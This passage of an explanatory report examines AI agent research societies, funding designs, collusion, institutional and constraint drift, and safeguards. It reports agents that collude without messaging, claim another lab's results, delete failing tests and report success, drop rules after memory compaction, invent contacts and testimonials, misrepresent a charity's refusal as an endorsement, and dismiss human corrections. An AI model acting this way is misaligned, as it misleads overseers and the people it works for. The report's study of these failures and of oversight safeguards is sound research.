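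Each principal investigator in those labs then decides independently whether to respond. One may propose to reanalyse the published data for $2,000. Another may decline, which requires writing a full document arguing against the work. The investigator could argue, for instance, that nearly all the trials used a low dose, so no reanalysis can settle the question. The city keeps these refusals, and whoever wrote the call can read them. They resemble entries in a dissent log, and would be easier to score later if each included a prediction.

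Next, three AI judges score each proposal separately. One judges whether the method would support the claim, one whether the work is worth the credit it would use, and one whether it is worth the risk. Experiments with markets of language models have found that the first offer to arrive has an advantage, and the separate scores guard against this bias. The highest-ranked proposals receive grants until the call's budget runs out, and unspent credit goes back to the pool.

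A principal investigator with a grant directs the pipeline of agents that carries out the project, then submits a report that gives the source of every number. The report goes into the city's library, and the investigator presents it at the next periodic conference. Later proposals can cite the report.

A lab receives its credit before it does the work, so it doesn't lose credit if its result is negative. The designers also tell principal investigators that their purpose is to advance their field, so that a narrower claim or a reasoned decision to stop counts as an outcome. In one test, the designers asked a group for hand-checkable proofs of tighter limits on a number in combinatorics that people have only pinned down by computer search. The group found no such proof and did not invent one. It reported the best limits it could verify and where each technique got stuck. This is the behaviour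 the rule is meant to encourage, though it is a single anecdote.

### Mavericks, followers and skeptics

Each principal investigator also has one of three roles. Mavericks propose work whose results could be very good or very poor. Followers extend directions that already look promising. Skeptics propose replications, stress tests and attempts to refute earlier results.

The first two roles, maverick and follower, come from simulations of scientific communities. In these models, mavericks avoid approaches that others have tried and account for much of the community's progress. Researchers still disagree about when a mixture of mavericks and followers does better. A second setting, risk tolerance, controls how far a principal investigator will stray from its lab's mandate. By changing the mix of roles and the risk tolerances, a designer can make the whole set of projects bolder or safer without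 assigning projects directly.

Watney writes in *Using X-Labs to Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs* that human grant reviewers tend to favour predictable proposals that closely resemble past work. Research City has a separate judge for boldness, which scored proposals about twelve points lower than the other two judges did on a 100-point scale. Either bold proposals are rare or the judge is too harsh, and Asaria and colleagues suggest rescoring the same proposals with a modified judge to find out. A judge that marks everything down by the same amount would leave the ranking unchanged, so the size of the gap matters less than whether the judge scores risky proposals worth funding above those that aren't.

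Skeptics in Research City compete for credit like the other agents, and the city records their negative results as contributions. They never exchange messages with the investigators whose work they check. This separation makes them more independent than Ghosh's Red Team, which worked inside the company it criticised, but it also limits their power. A skeptic can't stop a project or attach conditions to it, and it can test a result only if the panel thinks the test is worth the resources.

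### The governor's four levers

The human who governs the city, called the mayor, can write calls, choose which labs to invite, shape the review (by editing the judges' instructions or by grading proposals alongside them) and set the size of the pool. The pool size is the only one of these four that is a quantity rather than text, and Asaria and colleagues see it as the natural point of human control if a society ever starts rewriting its own institutions.

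The mayor allocates budgets and doesn't assign tasks, but the difference is one of degree. A call to "improve our understanding of ageing" leaves labs a lot of choice, while a call to "reanalyse the supplement trials that used high doses" leaves them little to choose beyond the method and the budget they request. Labs can still refuse, and the mayor then learns that several agents thought the work was a mistake.

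### A disputed saving of 30%

The labs in Research City have roughly ten thousand researchers. They have filed about 150 proposals, of which a few dozen have become funded projects. In each round, no human had to act from the time the call for proposals opened until the first project reports.

The mayor began with one broad direction, to improve the pretraining of language models, and named no technique. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. After reading the literature, the labs converged on growth, which means building a large model from a smaller, already trained one. Asaria and colleagues present this as the population's own choice. But agents that start out similar and read the same papers may well choose the same topic, so their agreement is weak evidence that growth was the best one.

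One of the first labs measured a small gain from growing a trained model into a larger one, but left open whether to count the computing used to train the smaller model. Suppose training the small model uses 30 units of computing, growing it and finishing the training uses another 60, and training the same large model from scratch to the same quality uses 100. Growth then saves 40% if the first 30 units are left out, but only 10% if they are counted. Another lab found that its conclusion depended on this choice.

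When a later call went to every lab, one that had taken no part in the early work proposed to rebuild the whole training process and count the small model's training as part of the grown model's computing. Under this stricter accounting, its grown model had 17% lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) than the same model trained from scratch. The lab estimated that growth reached this quality with about 30% less computing. The advantage was more than twice as large as in the earlier paper.

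The lab trained each version three times. The gap between the two methods was almost a hundred times larger than the differences among the from-scratch runs, so chance variation within this set-up is unlikely to explain it. But repeated runs with the same code and data cannot show whether the result depends on that code or data. The lab had also assembled its own training text, and its from-scratch model scored quite differently from the earlier lab's.

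Several other labs, which never exchanged a message, tested the lab's claim of a 30% saving. Their results differed and so far only partly confirm it. The mayor has opened a new call to settle the matter. Nobody outside the project has reviewed the papers, and the lab itself did not establish why growth helps.

The episode shows that the funding rules can support disagreement. A lab with no stake in the original result won a grant to test it, and other labs then won grants to test the stronger claim. Asaria and colleagues suggest that a planner would have had to decide beforehand that the accounting was the problem. That is less convincing, because the first lab had raised the accounting question in its paper, where a planner could have read it and assigned the same rebuild. The mayor also wrote each later call in response to the labs' papers, which is a form of planning.

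### What a fair comparison would need

No one has yet compared a society, a planner and a swarm on equal computing budgets. Research City's design would allow it, since all three could receive the same calls and draw on equal pools. Asaria and colleagues plan to measure how varied the funded projects are, how well the judges' scores predict later reviews, and how many results each system gets per dollar. They have not yet settled which planner and swarm would make a fair comparison, or how long to run the test. The budget would also have to cover writing and judging proposals, which a swarm doesn't do.

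The closest existing evidence comes from a much smaller experiment. In *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Liu, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues, 2025), 16 agents searched data on three cancers for new findings. Each agent produced one report per round for 40 rounds. Two other agents reviewed each report without knowing its author, and a further agent compared related reports. The better half of the reports went into a shared archive. Agents could find collaborators through a public register of each agent's expertise, accepted papers and citations.

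The comparison group had 16 agents with the same budget but no archive, register or collaboration. Liu and colleagues asked a cancer expert to rate the 25 top-ranked findings from each group, and the expert rated the network's findings as more novel and of higher quality. Almost half of the independent agents' findings were near-duplicates, while the network's top 25 contained none. One agent in the network extended a colleague's result on two genes into a wider account of how cells die in kidney cancer. Other researchers later published part of that account independently.

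The study supports giving agents a shared archive, but it can't separate the archive's effect from that of reputation or collaboration, because the independent agents lacked all three. An agent that can look up earlier findings will avoid repeating them even if no one counts citations. The duplicates may also have affected the ratings, because the researchers had to go further down the independent group's ranking to collect 25 different findings, and quality was probably lower there.

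The experiment also did not test competition for resources, because every agent received a research session in every round regardless of its earlier performance. A good reputation could help an agent attract collaborators but not gain more computing power.

### Rewards before or after the work

Three other designs divide research or other work among agents with explicit rules, and all of them pay later than Research City does.

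*MACC* (Oyama, Sakurai and Kashima, 2026) proposes a competition in which agents from different owners analyse the same data. The agents post their models, settings and scores on a shared board, which helps others avoid repeating them. Participants earn rewards for good results, and possibly for intermediate ones. If one agent reproduces another's result under the same conditions, both receive a reward, which gives agents a reason to document their work clearly. A program could also adjust the reward rules in response to what agents do. Oyama and colleagues have not yet run any experiments.

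*From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes ClawdLab, which organises agents into labs under a principal investigator. Each agent has a fixed role. A scout, for example, can only review literature. When an agent completes a task, any member of the lab can file a critique, which the lab must resolve before it votes on the result. Only the principal investigator can open the vote, after checking the evidence with outside tools. In Weidener and colleagues' own account, this critique comes after the task is complete, although Asaria and colleagues describe it as a check before resources are spent.

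A companion site, Beach.science, is meant to reward useful contributions with computing credit, but the reward scheme is not yet running. So far only the developers' own agents have used ClawdLab.

Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, designed an economy for agents with different owners, not specifically for research. Agents vote on how to split a goal into tasks and on each task's budget, then bid to carry the tasks out. The winning bid is the one with the highest score:

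score = 0.6 × (reputation × skill match) + 0.4 × (1 − price ÷ budget).

Payment comes after software, or a second agent repeating the work, has verified the result. Humans settle disputes, and the agent's owner bears any penalty. As of April 2026, pilot studies with five agents had finished and the main experiments were still in progress.

| System | Who divides the work | When credit or reward arrives | Who checks the results |
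|---|---|---|---|
| Research City | AI judges rank proposals that answer a human's calls | Before the work | Skeptics with grants of their own |
| MACC | Each agent picks its own experiments | After a result or a successful reproduction | Other participants |
| ClawdLab and Beach.science | An agent leads each lab; members pick tasks that fit their roles | After quality checks (planned) | Critics and the lab's leader, then a vote |
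| AgentCity | Agents vote on tasks and bid for them | After verification | Software and other agents; humans in disputes |

Paying agents after the work is done protects the budget, because agents that produce nothing aren't paid. But the agent or its owner then bears the loss when work fails, which discourages long or risky projects. If the society pays beforehand, it bears that loss instead, and a panel has to judge work that doesn't exist yet. The better choice probably depends on how well the panel can predict results and how reliably others can verify them, but none of the four projects has measured either.

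### When early winners keep winning

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described how recognition in science goes mostly to those who already have it, which he called the Matthew effect. Asaria and colleagues expect the same effect among agents as soon as reputation affects funding.

Under AgentCity's formula, a lead in reputation can quickly become an advantage in winning work. Suppose two agents both have a skill match of 0.9 for a task. The established agent has a reputation of 0.9 and asks for 90% of the budget, which gives it a score of about 0.53. A newcomer starts with a reputation of 0.5, so it has to bid less than 36% of the budget to win. AgentCity limits how far one agent can dominate, but with 15 or more competitors the limit still allows a single agent about 63% of the tasks. Ruan and Zhang also let agents with a high reputation earn up to 25% more for the same task, which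 widens the gap.

Research City can hide reputations from its judges. If the judges can see them, the design adds a lottery among proposals near the funding line. Suppose the budget covers ten projects. The panel could fund its top six and draw lots for the other four places among the next twelve. A proposal ranked eleventh because its author was unknown would then have a one-in-three chance of funding, whereas a strict ranking would reject it.

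A lottery would also help the society evaluate its judges. Because chance decides which projects near the funding line run, the society can check whether those with higher scores produce better results, without the usual distortion from funding only the favourites. A narrow lottery is enough if scores predict results, but if they don't, the lottery can cover a wider range of scores with little loss of good research.

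Reputation in Research City comes from successful projects, but the designers have not settled whether a well-executed negative result counts as a success. If it doesn't, skeptics will fall behind followers in reputation, even though they lose no credit for their refutations.

### Too many proposals

A small call for proposals in Research City drew close to a hundred. Human scientists write fewer proposals because writing takes so long; according to Watney, the best investigators spend nearly half their time on grant applications. Agents don't have this limit, and 52 of them had already posted 924 hypotheses on Beach.science when its developers described it.

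Asaria and colleagues list three possible remedies but have tested none of them. An application fee would make agents consider more carefully whether to apply, but it would burden labs with little credit the most. A cap on proposals per lab treats labs equally, though a lab allowed only one proposal may choose its safest. A quick first screening would save the judges time, but it could reject unusual ideas before the boldness judge sees them. Since reviews take few resources compared with experiments, a hundred proposals may be manageable, and the remedies would become more useful if a call attracted thousands.

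### Collusion without messages

Reviewers and applicants sometimes collude in human peer review, and simulated agents have done the same. Research City prevents direct collusion by never letting judges and applicants exchange messages. As a result, an applicant can't correct a judge that has misunderstood its proposal, but allowing replies would make direct collusion possible again.

However, agents may not need to exchange messages to collude. Asaria and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models set prices and could observe one another only through those prices, but still charged more than a competitive market would allow. Telling agents not to collude may not help much. In another set of simulated markets, a written ban did not reliably reduce collusion, while enforced rules cut severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%.

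MACC rewards both the agent that reported a result and the agent that successfully reproduces it, so two agents with the same owner could confirm each other's invented results. Oyama and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Choosing the reproducing agent at random would make such collusion harder.

AgentCity looks for collusion in the votes. Each agent ranks all the options, and software flags groups whose rankings are suspiciously similar. Ruan and Zhang concede that the software may miss a group that coordinates only on important votes. It also seems likely to flag honest agents built on the same language model, because they may rank the options alike without coordinating.

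### Another lab's experiment

In one funded project in Research City, an agent listed the jobs running on the shared computers, treated another lab's experiment as its own earlier work and cited the results. It is unclear whether this was confusion or something closer to theft. An agent that knows its past only from files could easily make this mistake. A check for invented figures would not have caught it, because the numbers were real.

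Research City kept the labs' identities separate, but all of them ran on the same infrastructure, where an agent could see every lab's jobs. Asaria and colleagues conclude that rules protect only the resources they cover, and list shared infrastructure as an unsolved problem. Showing each agent only its own lab's jobs would be a simple first step. AgentCity requires each agent to register a fingerprint of its work log before anyone evaluates the result. A similar rule in Research City would make it possible to check whether the lab that reports a number also ran the experiment behind it.

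## How rules and beliefs change without a decision

The mayor of Research City can change which projects get funded by rewriting the judges' instructions, but a society's rules can also change in practice without anyone rewriting them. Suppose the mayor requires labs to test every supplement at two doses, but lets one lab test a single dose because it doesn't have enough of the supplement for two. If other labs copy that trial, single-dose trials become normal even though the written rule hasn't changed.

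Institutional drift is a gradual change in a society's working rules, beliefs or aims that nobody decided on. The table compares it with other ways practice can change.

| Kind of change | Example | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate rule change | The mayor allows single-dose trials | Somebody made the decision and can explain it |
| One-off error | One agent forgets the second dose | The next trial uses two doses again |
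| Attack | An outsider plants a note claiming that the rule has lapsed | Somebody wanted the change and hid it |
| Institutional drift | Labs copy a single-dose trial until most trials use one dose | Practice has changed, and no decision explains it |

Error, drift and deliberate change can overlap. An error turns into drift when later agents build on it. Deliberate changes can also add up to something nobody chose. Kozobarich describes an experiment by the political scientist Andy Hall in which agents wrote a constitution to guide their policy recommendations. The constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents eventually spent more time debating procedure than making policy.

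### How one rule weakens

In this invented example, the two-dose rule passes through a summary, a handoff and a memory update.

| Step | What the next agent reads | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The mayor's rule | "Test every supplement at two doses before reporting no effect. Only the mayor can grant an exception." | Nothing |
| Summary of the first lab's history | "Two doses required; exception granted for this trial." | Who can grant exceptions, and why this lab got one |
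| Handoff to an agent planning the next trial | "Two doses, with exceptions where needed." | That the exception covered one trial |
| Memory update after three more single-dose trials | "Usual design: one dose." | The rule |

Each step is reasonable on its own. The summary contains everything the first lab needs to finish its trial. The handoff shortens an accurate sentence. The agent planning the next trial is short of money and uses an exception it thinks it is allowed. The curator who updates the memory describes recent practice correctly. The original rule is still in the archive, but a new agent that reads "usual design: one dose" has no reason to look for it.

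Real memory systems make mistakes at these same points. *HaluMem*, which tests each stage of a memory system separately, finds that such systems invent, distort and omit information, and store conflicting entries.

### Five forms of constraint drift

In *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) study a narrower problem they call constraint drift. (This is a different Li from the one cited for the mudslide example.) Constraint drift occurs when a safety rule that agents had at the start of a task stops governing what they do. A rule has force only if the agent still has it when it acts and the rule is tied to the permission the agent is using. Somebody must also be able to check the action against the rule and find out afterwards why the system allowed it.

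Li and colleagues take their examples from programming. The research examples in the table are invented.

| Form | Programming example | Research example |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | "Do not delete files outside the login module" becomes "clean up irrelevant files" | "Exclude animals only for reasons fixed in advance" becomes "exclude outliers" |
| Authority | An agent with permission to read settings starts editing them | An agent asked to check another lab's analysis corrects that lab's data |
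| Information flow | A secret access key ends up in a message between agents | The agent that marks a test mentions the answers to the agent training the model |
| Accountability | A log shows that an agent deleted a file, but not who authorised it | A report shows that a lab dropped 12 animals, but not on what grounds |
| Pressure for task success | An agent deletes a failing test and reports that the program works | An agent keeps changing the outcome it measures until the trial shows an effect |

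These forms of drift often occur together. The two-dose rule lost the words "only the mayor" through memory drift, which led to authority drift as labs began granting themselves exceptions. Constraint drift differs from reward hacking, where an agent exploits a badly chosen goal. In constraint drift, the rule may be good, but it no longer controls the action it was meant to control.

Pressure for success has a human parallel in the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Earlier flights had returned safely despite damage to the seals in their booster rockets, and NASA came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the decisions that led to the loss, called this process the normalisation of deviance. Single-dose trials could become acceptable in the same way if none of them caused visible trouble. But people at NASA knew about the damage and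 discussed it, while an agent that works from a summary may never have seen the rule it is breaking.

Li and colleagues tested only part of their framework, using 4,979 recorded runs in which agents handled private information. Agents leaked some of it in their final output in 27.2% of runs, in messages to one another in 68.8%, and in shared memory in 46.7%. Filtering the final output reduced leaks there to 2.9% of runs but did not change the other two rates, so a check at the end of a task would miss most of the leaks. The study did not compare earlier and later behaviour, so it can't show that a rule weakened over time. It also did not test authority drift or pressure for success. The evidence for memory drift is much stronger.

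### What summarising does to a rule

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured what happens to a rule when a system compacts an agent's history. In each episode, an agent received a rule, did a long series of harmless tasks, and then got a request it could fulfil only by breaking the rule. For example, the rule might forbid emailing anyone outside the company, and the request might be to email a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checked the agent's final action, such as the address on the email, so counting violations required no human or AI judgement.

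Five of the nine tasks involved rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit of $100 or a requirement to write emails in English. The other four involved general safety norms, such as not deleting a live database. Chen ran every task three times with each of seven models under seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes, or 189 per condition. The table shows how often agents took the forbidden action in three of the conditions.

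| Model | No rule given | Rule in full view | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

Agents that never had a rule took the forbidden action 47% of the time (first column), so the rise from 0% to 30% means that a single compaction undid roughly two thirds of the rule's effect. With DeepSeek and Kimi, violations were more common after compaction than without a rule. Chen suggests that a summary can make the pending request seem normal while leaving out the reason to refuse it. But each figure for a single model comes from only 27 episodes, and DeepSeek's 59% after compaction and 37% without a rule amount to 16 and 10 violations,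 a difference that could be chance. The overall effect is better supported, because in a larger run with five of the models, compaction raised violations by 37 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 43.

Several further tests indicate that agents broke the rule because its text was missing. They never broke it in the 90 episodes where an AI judge found the rule still in the compacted history, but broke it in 38% of the 315 episodes where it was gone. GLM-5.1 also obeyed the rule throughout a long, uncompacted history, so length alone did not cause the violations. It broke the rule in 60% of episodes when Chen gave it a summary without the rule, and in none when Chen put the rule back. The comparison with NASA fails here too, because people who have got used to a risk do not usually return to their old standards after rereading one sentence.

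Chen also had some models write summaries for others and ran 15 episodes per combination. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of episodes when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's rate fell from 93% with its own summaries to 13% with GLM's. An agent's good record may therefore depend more on the model that summarises its history than on the agent. In a society where agents hand work to one another, testing each agent alone would miss this.

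The rules most at risk are those an agent would have no reason to follow unless told to. Violations rose by 50 points for organisation-specific rules but only 6 for general safety norms, since most models refuse to delete a live database even without being told. The two-dose rule is organisation-specific, as are most rules a research society would make for itself.

The share of summaries that kept the rule dropped from 88% to 23% as the limit on their length fell from 300 words to 15. Violations increased with repeated compaction, reaching 78% after four rounds. A project that starts a fresh agent from a summary every day would go through four rounds in less than a week. Violations did not rise when the rule was in the system message, a block of instructions that the software leaves out of compaction, but they rose by 50 percentage points when the rule came from a user and by 45 when it was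 an entry in memory.

Chen designed the experiment to expose the problem by setting tight limits on the summaries, stating each rule early on, and always ending with a request to break it. A society that repeats its rules, or whose agents seldom face such requests, would see fewer violations. But the effect also appeared outside Chen's own software. With the summariser from LangMem, an existing memory toolkit, DeepSeek broke the rule in 95% of 20 runs and GLM in 70%. An outsider who can add text to an agent's history can also make the agent more likely to lose a rule.

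### Copying what memory contains

Once a departure from the rules is in memory, later agents may copy it. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied agents that look up similar past tasks before starting a new one. One agent answered questions about health records, another predicted the path of a car, and a third identified attacks on a network. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following.

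Similar tasks often have similar correct answers, so the resemblance alone does not prove that agents copy. Another test with the driving agent gives stronger evidence. The researchers kept the retrieved examples the same but replaced the agent's stored predictions with correct ones, and its performance improved immediately. When the agent stored every attempt, the gap between the corrected and uncorrected versions widened over time, as one would expect if the agent was copying its mistakes and storing the copies.

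The researchers also compared rules for what enters memory. All the agents started with 100 to 180 examples and ran mostly on GPT-4o-mini, a small model.

| What the system adds to memory | Health records (accuracy) | Driving (success rate) | Network attacks (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
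| Attempts that match a known correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new on two of the tasks and made almost no difference on the third. The last row shows how much agents can gain from good memories when the correct answers are known. Removing entries that seemed unhelpful also helped only when the judge was good. On the network task, accuracy rose to 67.7% when the system judged entries by the correct answers but fell to 53.1% when a language model judged them.

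A memory can also influence unrelated decisions. According to *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent that remembers a preference for economy travel may choose the "economy" setting in a tool that has nothing to do with travel. A scan of 6,062 publicly available tools flagged 608 with settings that seemed open to this effect. In a sample, the researchers shifted the agent's choice in 42 of 50 flagged tools and 3 of 50 others. Because they were trying to cause the effect, these figures show that many tools are vulnerable, but not how often it happens in ordinary use. In a research society, a note that one project was short of money might lead an agent to choose a smaller sample for another project.

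An error can return after someone deletes the entry that contained it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026; not the Wang team behind Sibyl) describes how this can happen. A faulty rule influences what an agent does, the system stores a record of the run, and another agent later reads that record and infers the same rule. For instance, if somebody deleted "usual design: one dose" from the society's memory, the archive would still hold four single-dose trials, and the next curator to read them could easily write the same sentence.

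There is suggestive evidence that harmful stored rules give rise to new ones. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as harmful if agents that retrieved it did worse than agents that didn't. In most of six settings, new rules were more likely to be flagged if they came from runs in which an agent had seen a flagged rule, by as much as 55 percentage points. But agents may have retrieved some rules mainly on hard tasks, which would make those rules look harmful. The researchers also don't report how many rules were in each group.

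A more direct comparison supports the weaker claim that keeping inferred rules can do harm. Some agents wrote advice for each task from stored records of past runs and then discarded it, while others kept the advice for later tasks. The agents that discarded it did better in all four settings, by 3 to 28 points. The comparison cannot show that deleted errors return, because agents that simply reused bad advice would produce the same result.

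### Mistaken beliefs in the AI Village

These experiments follow one agent at a time, mostly over short tasks. The AI Village has run since April 2025, and its agents keep their memories from one goal to the next. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that the organisers usually send only one to four messages a week after setting a goal. The agents therefore have weeks to build on their own notes.

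In May 2025 the agents set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people. They came to believe they had a list of 93 contacts, which had never existed. According to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025), they spent hours searching for the file, and one agent reported digital fingerprints for files that weren't there. Viewers told them the list was imaginary. Ten days later an organiser still had to explain that no sign-ups had gone missing, and that one agent had probably made up the claim before the others copied it into their memories. A language model wrote most of AI Digest's account, and AI Digest warns that it may contain mistakes, but it quotes the organiser's message directly.

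Agents do not always accept corrections from people. Kozobarich reports that humans told agents that a document they had spent a day looking for did not exist, and the agents took this as gaslighting. Their logs contained records of their searches and discussions, which they treated as evidence that the document was real. One agent later wrote a history of the Village that described the incident as the moment when agents chose to trust their collective experience over official statements.

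Another false belief started with a charity's refusal. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes how several agents built on Claude models made a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, then emailed charities to promote it. Only Heifer International answered, and it declined. One agent reasoned that the polite refusal showed the charity had reviewed the tool, and told the others this was "social proof". In later emails, agents wrote that the charity had validated the tool and was deploying it around the world.

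Pressure to persuade seems to have contributed to the false emails at least as much as lossy summaries did. One agent's memory contained both the refusal and the supposed endorsement, and it still wrote the false emails. The same agents also promoted a puzzle game, this time with no false claim to start from. Most of them wrote accurately at first, then began to invent users and testimonials after five to ten emails. Summaries are a more likely cause of another habit that AI Village reports. An agent running OpenAI's o3 often invented placeholder details, such as a username, and later forgot that it had invented them.

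Some beliefs last because they stop an agent from gathering evidence against them. AI Digest's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) describes an agent that kept in its memory a long list of message threads that it thought it had to avoid to prevent a "context collapse". It could hardly find out that the threads were harmless without opening one. The labs in Zollman's model get stuck similarly when they stop testing the better method. Another agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, believed for weeks that a hostile adversary was sabotaging its computer. In June 2026 the organisers asked the whole Village to help. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) reports that the agent then ran some basic network tests and gave up the belief within an afternoon.

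A rule can also stop working even though its full text stays in memory. One agent sent the same feedback twice, although its notes told it to check for earlier messages first. AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) reports that when the organisers asked the agents to improve their memories, this agent concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves". In Chen's experiment, by contrast, agents always obeyed a rule that survived compaction. There, the forbidden request itself would remind an agent of the rule, whereas the agent in the Village had to remember to check without a prompt.

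Aims can also drift. *The Best Lack All Conviction*, by an outside observer, describes a week in which the agents were supposed to start a blog but spent much of their time fixing code that was apparently left over from an earlier goal on global poverty. A spectator explained that one agent had continued its own project and drawn the others in.

Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* presents the project as a way to find behaviour that standard benchmarks might miss. The project does this well, because one documented case is enough to show that something can happen, and the transcripts often show how a belief spread. The cases cannot show how common such beliefs are, because observers tend to write about the striking ones. Causes are also hard to identify, because the models, the goals and the number of agents have all changed over time. To find out how much summaries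 contribute, researchers would need to give two similar groups of agents the same goal and give only one group easy access to its full history. They can at least count cases now, because the organisers have released more than a year of transcripts.

### A simulation of drift over many interactions

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) simulates long-term decline in 847 workflows across business automation, finance and regulatory compliance, some with more than 1,000 interactions between agents. In the simulation, systems that had drifted completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones.

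These are projections from Rath's simulation of how agents built on GPT-4 and two Claude 3 models might behave, not measurements of deployed systems, so the size of the fall depends on the simulation's assumptions. The paper's small p-values show that the gap is large compared with the simulation's random variation, but they are not evidence that the assumptions are right.

Some of the results also follow from how Rath defines drift. A system counts as drifted if it scores below 0.70 on an index that combines 12 measures, including how often agents agree and how often a human has to step in. Unsurprisingly, then, drifted systems have more conflicts and need more human help. The index may be more useful than the projections, because it includes things an operator of a real society could track, such as which tools agents choose and whether they keep to their roles.

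Rath also simulated possible remedies. In one, an agent condenses the history every 50 turns, which cuts the projected drift by about half. But condensing the history could also erase rules, as it did in Chen's experiment with real models.

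## Proposed safeguards against institutional drift

The two-dose rule faded because agents acted on shortened copies of it and nothing stopped them. Proposed safeguards against this kind of drift serve four purposes.

| Job | Safeguards | What they would catch | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a fixed reference | A charter outside the agents' memory | Rules that summaries drop or reword | An agent that reads a rule and ignores it |
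| Enforce rules at the point of action | A check before each critical action; automatic penalties | Forbidden actions, whatever the agent remembers | Actions that bypass the check; rules too vague for a program |
| Detect change | Repeated tests on held-back tasks; counts of how often checks fire | Gradual shifts that no single action reveals | Changes in areas nobody tests |
| Control amendments | Separation of powers, appeals, human approval | Rule changes that nobody authorised | Bad changes that somebody did authorise |

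A society probably needs all four safeguards. For example, held-back tests can show that decisions have changed, but someone needs the original charter to tell whether the new decisions break the rules.

### A charter that agents cannot rewrite

A charter is a statement of purpose and limits, stored where the agents it governs cannot rewrite it. In the supplement example, it would contain the two-dose rule, the name of whoever can grant exceptions, and the purpose of the research. The software would show each new agent the exact text instead of a summary.

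Chen's experiment on compaction offers some support, because violations did not rise when the rule was in a part of the prompt that compaction does not change. But the experiment tested single agents on short tasks, and nobody seems to have compared societies with and without a charter over several months.

The wording of a charter also matters. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested several ways of stating or enforcing one rule. An agent working for one organisation had a confidential file and a task that needed a specialist. It could use a specialist in its own organisation or a better one outside, but it could send the file outside only with approval or, in some cases, after removing the sensitive parts. The experiment made the inside option less and less attractive. It used four language models, with 384 episodes for each arrangement.

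| Arrangement | Episodes with a violation (of 384) | Tasks finished within the rules (of 384) |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 | 332 |
| Short written rule | 27 | 349 |
| Detailed written rule | 0 | 365 |
| Detailed rule plus the file's original permission | 7 | 359 |
| Guard that checks the file's current label | 22 | 358 |
| Guard that checks the original restriction | 0 | 367 |

The detailed rule stated that summarising, translating or relabelling a file does not lift the restriction on it. A charter could similarly name the ways a rule might gradually weaken, for instance by stating that an exception for one trial never covers another. Adding text does not always help, though, since agents that also saw the file's original permission broke the rule seven times.

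Zero violations in 384 episodes is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 1%. In each episode, one agent made all the decisions and took at most six actions. The experiment therefore shows that a clear rule can work at the start of a project, but not that it will still work months later.

### Checking each action against the current rules

Li and colleagues, who described constraint drift, propose that an agent's memory of a rule should not matter when it takes a critical action. In their design, Constraint State Governance, a separate layer of software holds the rules and checks such actions before they happen. It works in four steps:

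1. **Sign the rule.** Somebody translates the two-dose rule into a condition that a program can check. The software combines this condition with a hash of the original wording, the rule's scope, its priority over other rules, an expiry date and a version number. It then adds a cryptographic signature, which stops matching if anyone alters the rule.
2. **Publish the current state.** The software keeps a list of the rules in force, each agent's permissions, remaining budgets, labels on sensitive data and any permissions that somebody has withdrawn. It signs a short code calculated from this list and gives the code to the agents.
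3. **Check before the action.** An agent that wants to act submits the proposed action, the code, its permission and its evidence. The action goes ahead only if it passes every check.
4. **Log the decision.** The software records the action, the evidence, the decision and the reason, including when it refuses. It then calculates a new code from the previous one and the new entry: new code = H(previous code, H(entry)), where H is the hash function. If somebody later changes an old entry, all the codes after it stop matching.

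In this invented example, two labs each want to add a report of "no effect" to the shared library.

| Check | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent have the code for the current rules? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it have permission to file this lab's reports? | Yes | Yes |
| May this information go into the library? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the report meet the two-dose condition? | Yes, it covers a low dose and four times that dose | No, it covers one dose and cites an exception for another lab's trial |
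| Has the agent attached its evidence? | Yes | Yes |
| Decision | Permitted | Refused |

Lab B can run the second dose or ask the mayor for its own exception. Its agents may still be working from the summary "two doses, with exceptions where needed", but it no longer has any authority. If the mayor had added a rule that morning, an agent with yesterday's code would fail the first check and have to fetch the new rules.

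Li and colleagues tested a reduced version on their recorded runs with private information. Checking messages and memory entries, as well as the final output, lowered the share of runs with a leak in messages from 68.8% to 3.3% and the share with a leak anywhere from 68.9% to 5.7%.

The strictest setting prevented every leak but removed all the information agents were allowed to include in their final output. A more selective setting kept all of that information but let forbidden information through in 1.7% of the test runs. These results come from replaying old runs, so the agents could not react to a blocked message, for instance by rewording it.

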